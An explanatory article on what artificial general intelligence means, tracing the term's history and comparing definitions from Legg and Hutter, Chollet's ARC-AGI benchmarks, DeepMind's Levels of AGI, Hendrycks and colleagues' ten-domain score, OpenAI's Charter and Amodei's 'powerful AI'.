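# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, and why some AI leaders expect it to change more than other software

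## What AGI means and how the term arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition, and *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, notes that there is no agreed test for whether a machine qualifies. Several companies nonetheless say they are building it, and some of their leaders expect it to change the world more than any earlier technology. They base that expectation on how AGI would differ from the software most people already use.

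Ordinary software carries out functions that programmers wrote in advance and leaves the rest of the job to people. A spreadsheet adds columns, sorts rows and draws charts, and it does this equally well for a florist and a bank. The user decides what to calculate, notices when the sales forecast is absurd, and works out what to do about it. Copying the program costs almost nothing, which largely explains why software spread so fast, but a firm with ten thousand copies still needs people for everything the spreadsheet doesn't do.

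Machine learning changed how programmers produce such functions. Nobody can write down all the rules for turning French into English, so developers train translation systems on examples. The result is still narrow AI, meaning a system competent at one kind of task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, but it cannot draft a letter or check a lease. A general system would take on tasks its developers had not planned for. A user might ask it to check the lease and then repair a database, and it would have to learn whatever it didn't already know.

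### Generality, performance, autonomy and consciousness

People who argue about AGI are often arguing about different properties of a machine. These include its generality (how many kinds of task it can do), its performance (how well it does them) and its autonomy (how little supervision it needs). Whether the machine is conscious, meaning it has any experience of its own, is a different kind of question.

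In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Musser describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) as general though barely articulate. A calculator beats any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Early language models would attempt a sonnet, a contract summary or an explanation of photosynthesis, often badly, though their developers hadn't trained them specifically for any of these tasks.

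Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) turned the distinction into a grid, known as "Levels of AGI", in their paper *Position*. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate in English. A system at the level of the median skilled adult is "competent". One that outperforms everybody is "superhuman", and one that did so over a wide range of tasks would be a superintelligence. In looser use, superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

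Generality is harder to define than performance. Morris and colleagues define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. The two are therefore distinct but not fully independent, since lowering the standard makes the same machine more general. They also don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must master, and they sort systems into only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer five grades of breadth instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes them as objecting to the treatment of a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. The objection seems fair, because AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, yet it is classed as narrow alongside programs that play only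 chess.

The table below compares some familiar systems with AGI. The performance ratings for Deep Blue, AlphaFold and ChatGPT come from Morris and colleagues, who do not count a calculator as AI.

| System | Kinds of task | How well | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Better than anyone | Choose every sum |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Chess | At or above the 99th percentile of skilled players | Everything except pick the moves |
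| AlphaFold | Predicting protein shapes | Better than the top scientists | Choose the protein and use the result |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Mostly like an unskilled adult; like a competent one at short essays and simple code | Ask, check and correct |
| AGI | Most mental tasks | At least as well as people | As much or as little as its operators decide |

The last cell of the table covers autonomy, which Morris and colleagues rate on a separate scale. It runs from no AI (a person typing in a text editor) through AI as a tool and AI as a consultant to an agent that acts without continuous oversight. Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy workable, but people still choose the level. Morris and colleagues give the example that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner taking a driving test will have to switch the system off. A system with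 little ability can also be highly autonomous, such as a thermostat that runs for years without supervision.

OpenAI, unlike DeepMind, makes autonomy part of its definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an outside assessment of rival definitions, credits DeepMind's scheme with specifying exactly what role autonomy plays. It also points out that the choice of benchmarks and any later revision of the levels still depend on DeepMind. Because DeepMind is trying to build AGI, it has an interest in how the levels are defined.

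Consciousness entered the discussion through philosophy, where John Searle used the phrase "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and can literally understand things. Morris and colleagues set consciousness aside because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious, and because AGI is about what a system can do. On that approach, whether a machine could replace accountants is a separate question from whether it is conscious. People still confuse the two questions in everyday talk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

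### From a summer project to a company goal

The ambition behind AGI is about forty years older than the term. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for support for a two-month study by ten men the following summer. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

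The Dartmouth proposal included a three-sentence section on machines that improve themselves. That goal has since become known as recursive self-improvement, and there is now a large literature on it. The term refers to AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

Early AI researchers were very confident. Herbert Simon, another of the field's pioneers, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By the early 1970s researchers realized they had badly underestimated the problem, and funding agencies pressed them for useful applications. Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, but confidence collapsed again before the decade ended. Having promised too much twice, researchers stopped making such predictions, and most turned to well-defined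 problems such as speech recognition, where they could measure and sell their results.

Success at those problems did little to support the larger claim. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics said the machine had merely searched through enormous numbers of positions. Reading printed text and recognising speech had once been central problems of AI, but people came to see them as ordinary engineering once machines could do them. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this pattern, now called the AI effect, in which people stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine can do it.

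AI researchers tend to describe changes in the requirements for machine intelligence as moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are right. If a sceptic revises the requirements after every success and never says beforehand what would be enough, no evidence could count against the sceptic's view. But some revisions are justified. When only people played chess, skill at chess looked like a sign of broad ability, because anyone who played well could also do many other things. Deep Blue was a chess champion that could do nothing else, so it was correct to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability.

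The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was in a paper about arms races, from the same year as Deep Blue's victory. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials molecule by molecule. He feared that countries able to manufacture weapons without human labour would feel pressure to strike first. In this argument, he used the phrase to mean AI that could replace a human mind in any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not imitate the brain and "do not have to be 'conscious'".

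A few paragraphs of the paper also contain much of the reasoning that people now offer for expecting AGI to be unlike other software. Gubrud observed that a factory could turn out copies of such a machine without the twenty years of education that each human expert requires. Spreadsheets spread because software costs little to copy, but copies of this machine could also do the work that spreadsheets left to people. He added that machines at the human level could work as engineers on their own successors, and he cited the idea that this might set off an intelligence explosion beyond human understanding. He was writing about possibilities, decades before any system could confirm them, and he thought that real AI systems would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

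Gubrud's use of the phrase did not catch on, and the people who later popularized it had not read him. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the alternatives less. Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning, and the term implied that other systems, such as Deep Blue, were weak.

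Sources differ slightly on the dates. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, places his suggestion in 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". It also cites the book as 2007, though Goertzel dates it to 2005. Goertzel had doubts about the term from the beginning. He wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. He kept the term partly because "general" recalled the *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

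For some years, a small group on the edge of the field worked under the name AGI. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines got a reputation as a "nutcase". The group started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal the year after, but the term spread much further once businesses took it up. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which made general intelligence its aim, and OpenAI adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Musser credits the term with steering trillions of dollars of investment, and he argues that its meaning slipped along the way. He also sees a reversal of the AI effect. The field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance to keep them apart. The leading laboratories now want to close the gap, and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might already be here.

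### Comparing AGI with other technologies, and testing for it

Comparisons between AGI and electricity draw on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which people use across the whole economy and which prompts further inventions. "General" here refers to how widely a technology is used, so electricity qualifies even though it cannot perform a single mental task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that generality alone does not bring about broad social change, since the technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary innovations. A system could therefore pass every test of mental ability and still not meet some of these conditions.

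Most of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark for AGI, and argued that any such benchmark would have to keep changing because no one can list in advance everything a general intelligence might do. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the surrounding software that controls what it can see, remember and do. A harness might let the model search its own notes or run code it has written.

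Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes the result awkward to interpret. If the harness raises the score, crediting the model with more intelligence is like concluding that a person has become cleverer because they were handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, built-in tools included, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the bare model would be a poor guide to the product people use. Honest tests of the same model can therefore produce very different scores, depending on whether the harness is included.

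## Definitions based on mental ability

A test score is relevant to AGI only after someone has decided which abilities matter and how much of each is enough, and researchers have decided this in very different ways. The five definitions below all concern what a system can do mentally, not what its work is worth or how it affects the world. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, contributed to three of them, and his approach changed considerably between 2007 and 2026.

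### Universal intelligence

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any machine, however unlike a person. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a follow-up that Legg co-wrote, they began by surveying some 70 informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

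An agent, in their framework, is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any puzzle, exam or job fits this pattern, given a little imagination. Their measure is:

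Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string can't be printed by any program much shorter than the string itself.

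The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more elaborate formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

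Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game with a complexity of 2 bits and a maze with a complexity of 5 bits. Real environments would need much longer programs. The coin game has a weight of 2^(−2), or 0.25, and the maze has a weight of 2^(−5), or about 0.03. Agent A collects 0.4 of the reward in the coin game and all of it in the maze, so it scores 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.13. Agent B collects all of the reward in the coin game and none in the maze, yet it scores 0.25, nearly twice Agent A's score, because the coin game counts eight times as much as the maze.

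*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this weighting toward simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Legg and Hutter could reply that they intended this, since an agent that did well in most simple environments would be very flexible. But the environments people care about, such as a hospital ward, are presumably much more complex than that, and the measure gives them almost no weight.

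The formula ranks agents but sets no score above which an agent counts as AGI. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and future and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Deep Blue ranks near the bottom, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. That is the right result for a measure of generality. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might score no better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. Anyone who wanted to define AGI as "at least as universally intelligent as a person" would need to know how humans score, which nobody does.

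Nobody can calculate the score for a machine either. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. Finding the shortest program that produces an environment would require running all the shorter programs. Some of them never finish, and there is no general method for identifying them in advance. Legg and Hutter accepted this and said they had written a definition rather than a test. They compared it to randomness, which mathematicians also define in a way that no computer can fully check. If mathematicians instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. The same objection applies to defining AGI by a fixed set of benchmarks.

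Hutter himself raised a more damaging problem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" chosen to run it. Legg and Hutter had thought this a minor matter, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so changing the language can alter an environment's complexity by only a limited number of bits. In the toy example, three bits are enough to reverse the ranking. If another language describes the maze in 2 bits and the coin game in 5, Agent A scores 0.26 and Agent B scores 0.03. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved the much stronger result that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, however foolish, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes, and that another puts AIXI's score close to the minimum. Their construction gives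 a heavy weight to an environment that mimics all the others until the agent departs from the favoured behaviour, and then gives no further reward. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine, and they did not have one to offer.

### Learning new skills efficiently

Legg and Hutter remarked that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence has more to do with how quickly one learns. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a definition around learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He started from the idea that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge of the task or supplying enough practice. AlphaZero, for example, played millions of games against itself, and few people would be impressed by a person who needed that many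 to become good at chess.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns practice and what it already knows into new skills. Measuring it requires specifying a range of tasks and accounting for how much each task differs from what the system has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks neither could have anticipated, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. On this view, skill is a product of intelligence. An algorithm that trains game-playing networks may have some intelligence, while the finished network that plays one game has only a fixed skill.

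He also rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence without reference to people. People are good at puzzles that involve packing flat shapes, worse at packing solid ones, and very bad at packing four-dimensional ones, so even human intelligence is specialised. Chollet thought generality was always a matter of degree and relative to some range of tasks, which made AGI in an absolute sense a "conceptually unsound" goal. Some critics go further and call general intelligence itself incoherent. Chollet thought researchers could still aim for machines with the same range as people, and should measure those machines against people.

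Chollet's formal definition uses the same mathematics of shortest programs as universal intelligence, so nobody can apply it exactly. Researchers instead use the ARC-AGI puzzles, which he designed to go with it. The puzzles are unfamiliar because a fair comparison of learning requires everyone to start with roughly the same knowledge. They draw only on what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people seem to be born with. It consists of the assumptions that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with basic number and geometry. Chollet excluded words and even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

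The newest version has no examples to learn from. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a set of small games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out by experimenting how the game works and what counts as winning. The designers checked new games for originality by asking whether one program could solve two of them in less than half the length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike.

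The score depends on how many moves the player makes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the formula, which divides the human baseline by the system's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline for a level is 20 moves, a system that takes 40 gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 60 gets about 11%. In March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game, but by September the foundation had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness.

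The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency on the games, which is a much smaller claim than achieving AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as a way of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and says that the gap will move and need new tests. This is one of the better reasons for changing the requirements after a success, because the foundation announced it in advance.

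Keeping the puzzles unfamiliar has been difficult. The foundation believes that the first two versions leaked into the training of leading models, whether by accident or design. While solving an ARC task, Google's Gemini 3 reasoned about "green" and "magenta" squares. Its prompt contained only numbers, with no mention of ARC, yet the model had matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, then repeat the process until the private test puzzles are no longer new to it. In Chollet's terms, the model is gaining skill through practice.

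There are also doubts about the measurement. Chollet's definition is about efficiency in general, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves in the game, not the computation between them. A system that uses a whole data centre for a day on each move could score the same as a person who takes two seconds. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. The designers intended the difficulty to lie in reasoning, but if the paper is right, a low score may mostly reflect trouble seeing a grid of numbers as a picture. Even a perfect test of learning might leave something out. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we ordinarily mean by the word.

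### Levels of breadth and performance

The "Levels of AGI" grid, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, focuses more on what a system can do now than on how it got there. Its advantage over a single score is that it rates breadth and performance separately. The "emerging" level of performance covers systems that equal or slightly beat an unskilled person. The "competent" level begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, and "virtuoso" at the 99th, followed by "superhuman".

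The same steps apply separately to narrow and general systems, so AGI comes in grades. Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI, so by their definitions a kind of AGI already existed in 2023. They thought competent AGI, which no public system had then reached, was closest to what most people had meant by the term. Two people who use this grid and agree about what ChatGPT does can therefore still disagree about whether AGI exists, because one means emerging AGI and the other means competent AGI.

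Competent AGI is also a higher standard than it sounds. The system has to match the median translator at translation, the median tax lawyer at tax law, and the median professional in a wide range of other skilled work. It would be competent in more fields than any person has been.

The grid's weak point is its requirement of "a wide range" of tasks, which is vague, as Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?*. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 95 of 100 tasks, the 90th on 70 and the 99th on 40. It is competent AGI if a general system must meet the standard on nine tasks out of ten, expert AGI if two-thirds is enough, and virtuoso AGI if a third is enough. Until somebody fixes the share, people can use the grid to organise an argument about a system's level, but not to settle it.

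### Ten domains and a percentage

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and a large group of colleagues (2025) published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and lists the abilities this requires. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry. They took the list of abilities from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and analysed which scores tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of those psychologists, arranges the results as a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities beneath it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

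Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities into domains worth 10 points each. A system earns points by passing tests like the ones people take, and a score of 100% means AGI. The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
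| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, finding rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learned in earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
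| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction times, simple sums | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These scores are from October 2025, and OpenAI has released several more capable models since, so the 57% score does not measure the best AI available today. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Graders mark the tests by hand, so anyone could estimate a newer model's score.

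Both models scored zero on tests of long-term memory storage, which include asking for the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before, or the main conflict in a film from last weekend. GPT-5 knew a great deal, but nearly all of it came from training, and it did not keep learning from its users. Hendrycks and colleagues call this amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

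Hendrycks and colleagues also think that developers hide the problem with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A developer can paste an entire codebase or months of correspondence into the model's working memory at the start of each session, or attach a search tool. They argue that long inputs are expensive to process and overload the model's attention, and that the method fails for work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. Researchers disagree about whether a workaround counts as an ability, and those at DeepMind are more willing to count it.

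*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects to taking an ordinary average of the ten domain scores, because strong abilities then make up for missing ones. A zero in one domain lowers the maximum total by only a tenth, even if the missing ability severely limits the others. In a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero. Fourati's index averages over a range of formulas, from lenient to very strict about weak domains. On this index, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%, though Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.

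Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. That is weak support, since the percentages measure different things. The index is also partly arbitrary. Fourati replaces a zero with a millionth so that it doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. For a system with nine perfect scores and one zero, this makes the geometric mean about 25%, but using a thousandth instead would make it 50%. His objection is still a good reason not to treat 57% as "more than halfway to AGI". It is a weaker objection to the definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, which a system can reach on any of these formulas only with full marks in every domain. They also warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

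The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. Rhythm and music together are worth two points, the same as all of calculus, and the examples are all in English. It is also odd that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered all ten domains, which takes more than a degree. Many well-educated adults can't find an integral or pick out a wrong note, so they would not meet the definition of AGI.

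### Profiles measured against people

In spring 2026, Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind published a cognitive framework centred on testing people to see how well they perform. They argue that earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but not the same ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Mathematics and general knowledge have no entries of their own. Neither does speed, because it depends partly on hardware, but Burnell and colleagues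 would measure it alongside the ten. The list separates learning from memory, so a system that cannot take in a new fact has a different fault from one that learns it and later forgets it.

Under the protocol, researchers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. Researchers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

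Burnell and colleagues describe some landmarks in the profile, but they do not combine it into a total score or name a point at which a system becomes AGI. A system that falls below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One that beats the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would still want it scrutinized further.

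Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than matching an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do it (a half multiplied by itself ten times is 1 in 1,024). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true figure must be higher, but most people would still fail. The test can still be a reasonable standard for a machine that is supposed to replace any of us, but a system could fail it and be as general as an ordinary person.

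The framework's main limitation is that most of it is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the good tests in other areas are public, so the answers may be in models' training data. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in one faculty affects performance at real work. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

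Legg co-wrote the paper, but its framework differs considerably from his 2007 work. Universal intelligence covered every possible environment and did not require testing people. The new framework is narrower and less tidy, and its standard is whatever a sample of adults can do, but researchers could actually carry it out.

### One forgetful system, judged five ways

A system that matched a well-educated adult in nine of the domains in the table but scored zero for long-term memory storage could follow a long conversation and reason about a contract it had just read. By the next morning, it would have forgotten everything it had learned, so an office manager who explained the firm's invoicing rules on Monday would have to explain them again on Tuesday.

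Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost exactly this case. The system scores 90%, which falls short of AGI, and they say its amnesia would severely limit it despite the high total. On Fourati's index, which replaces the zero with one millionth, it would score about 38%.

The forgetful system has a universal intelligence score, but nobody can compute it and there is no pass mark to compare it with. Forgetting would still lower the score. A very short program could describe an environment that gives a reward only if the agent, after a million steps, repeats the first symbol it saw. Such environments get a lot of weight because they are simple, and a system without lasting memory would fail in them. How much this would lower its total depends on the reference machine.

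Under Chollet's approach, a system that retains nothing it learns from one day to the next could perhaps match people on the whole ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without being AGI as the foundation defines it. Each game is designed to fit into about 20 minutes of play, and although later levels build on earlier ones, a good working memory might be enough to carry the lessons forward. But people can learn Polish or the violin over several years, and such a system cannot acquire those skills at all, let alone as efficiently as a person.

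The system is most likely to qualify as AGI under the Levels of AGI definition. Nine out of ten domains is a wide range on most readings, and if the system also matched the median skilled adult on tasks within those domains, Morris and colleagues could reasonably call it competent AGI. But their description of a general system includes the ability to learn new skills. Anyone who treats this ability as a requirement, and expects the skills to last, would not call the system AGI.

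Burnell and colleagues would find a deep gap in the system's memory, and probably another in its learning, since they think a robust system should retain what it learns. They say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Their assessment might change if the developer gave the system a notebook, so that it could write down the invoicing rules on Monday and read its notes every morning. They judge what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and they test it with its built-in tools, so a good enough notebook could close the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues would consider the notebook another contortion.

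The notebook might be all the office manager needs. Looking after a client for several years would be a harder test of the notebook, because much of what an account manager learns about a client never gets written down. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict how much work a system could take over. The other four definitions do not directly predict this either.

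## Definitions based on work and effects on the world

OpenAI defined AGI by the work a system can do. Its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018 that is still on its website, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An office manager deciding whether to hire another clerk would learn more from this kind of definition than from a profile of ten mental faculties. But nearly every phrase in OpenAI's definition can be read in more than one way, so a system can meet it on one reading and fail on another.

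### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI gives no scale for "highly autonomous". A system that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check has some autonomy, but one that takes the client's call, drafts the contract, negotiates with the other side and files the result has much more. OpenAI's wording has also varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, refers only to "automated systems", and OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. The plural "systems" could also cover a collection of specialised programs, in which case a company could assemble AGI from tools for translation, bookkeeping and a few hundred other narrow tasks. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean this, given the word "general".

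The "humans" could be average adults, people who do the work for a living, or the best in the field. Most adults know very little tax law, so a system that gives mediocre tax advice outperforms them. Comparing it with practising tax advisers makes more sense, and researchers who have tried to measure this have generally compared AI with professionals. "Outperform" is also stricter than most economic purposes require, since an employer might switch to a system that only matched its staff but was much cheaper.

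The word "most" is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because the result depends on what is counted. Suppose, for illustration, that desk work earns 40% of all wages, and that a system is better than people at 90% of desk work, measured by wages. The system covers 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of all paid work, so it isn't AGI. If only desk work counts, it covers 90% and qualifies. The result changes again if we count whole jobs. If the missing 10% is part of every desk worker's day, such as 48 minutes of calming angry clients, the system can't do any job from start to finish, so its share is zero.

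Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, makes a similar distinction between knowledge work and knowledge workers. Windows Central quotes him as saying that software could probably automate today's knowledge work, and that sorting his email was never his life's goal. In his view, a system could take over most of the tasks people do now while they move on to others.

In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines now do most of what those farmers did by hand. Tractors and harvesters therefore outperform humans at most of the work that was economically valuable in 1800. They aren't considered AGI, because the farmers' descendants found work that these machines couldn't do. So the definition makes sense only if "work" means whatever people are paid for at the time, including jobs that appear after the machines do.

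That makes the standard hard to reach, but perhaps not as hard as it looks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, point out that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they moved into next. They argue that an AI able to automate all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arose. This seems right if the system gained its abilities through broad learning. A system trained on each existing job in turn would be more like the calculator, and less likely to be able to learn new jobs.

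### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he prefers "powerful AI", which he defines by a list of properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
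- It can go away and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies on the hardware used for training, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

Amodei summarizes this list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The items about copies and speed are unusual for a definition of this kind because they depend on how many chips the owner has. The same model on a single rack of machines would be just as clever, but it would not count as powerful AI. Including these items is reasonable if the aim is to predict effects, since one genius would change medicine much less than a million would. People could check most of the list before the system had changed anything,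 though nobody has a test for whether a system is smarter than a Nobel laureate.

A system could meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI without meeting the Charter's definition of AGI, or the reverse. A system with everything on Amodei's list could fail the Charter's definition if that is applied to all paid work, because it couldn't wire a house until somebody built the robots. A system slightly better than the typical worker at most jobs could meet the Charter's definition without being a genius at anything.

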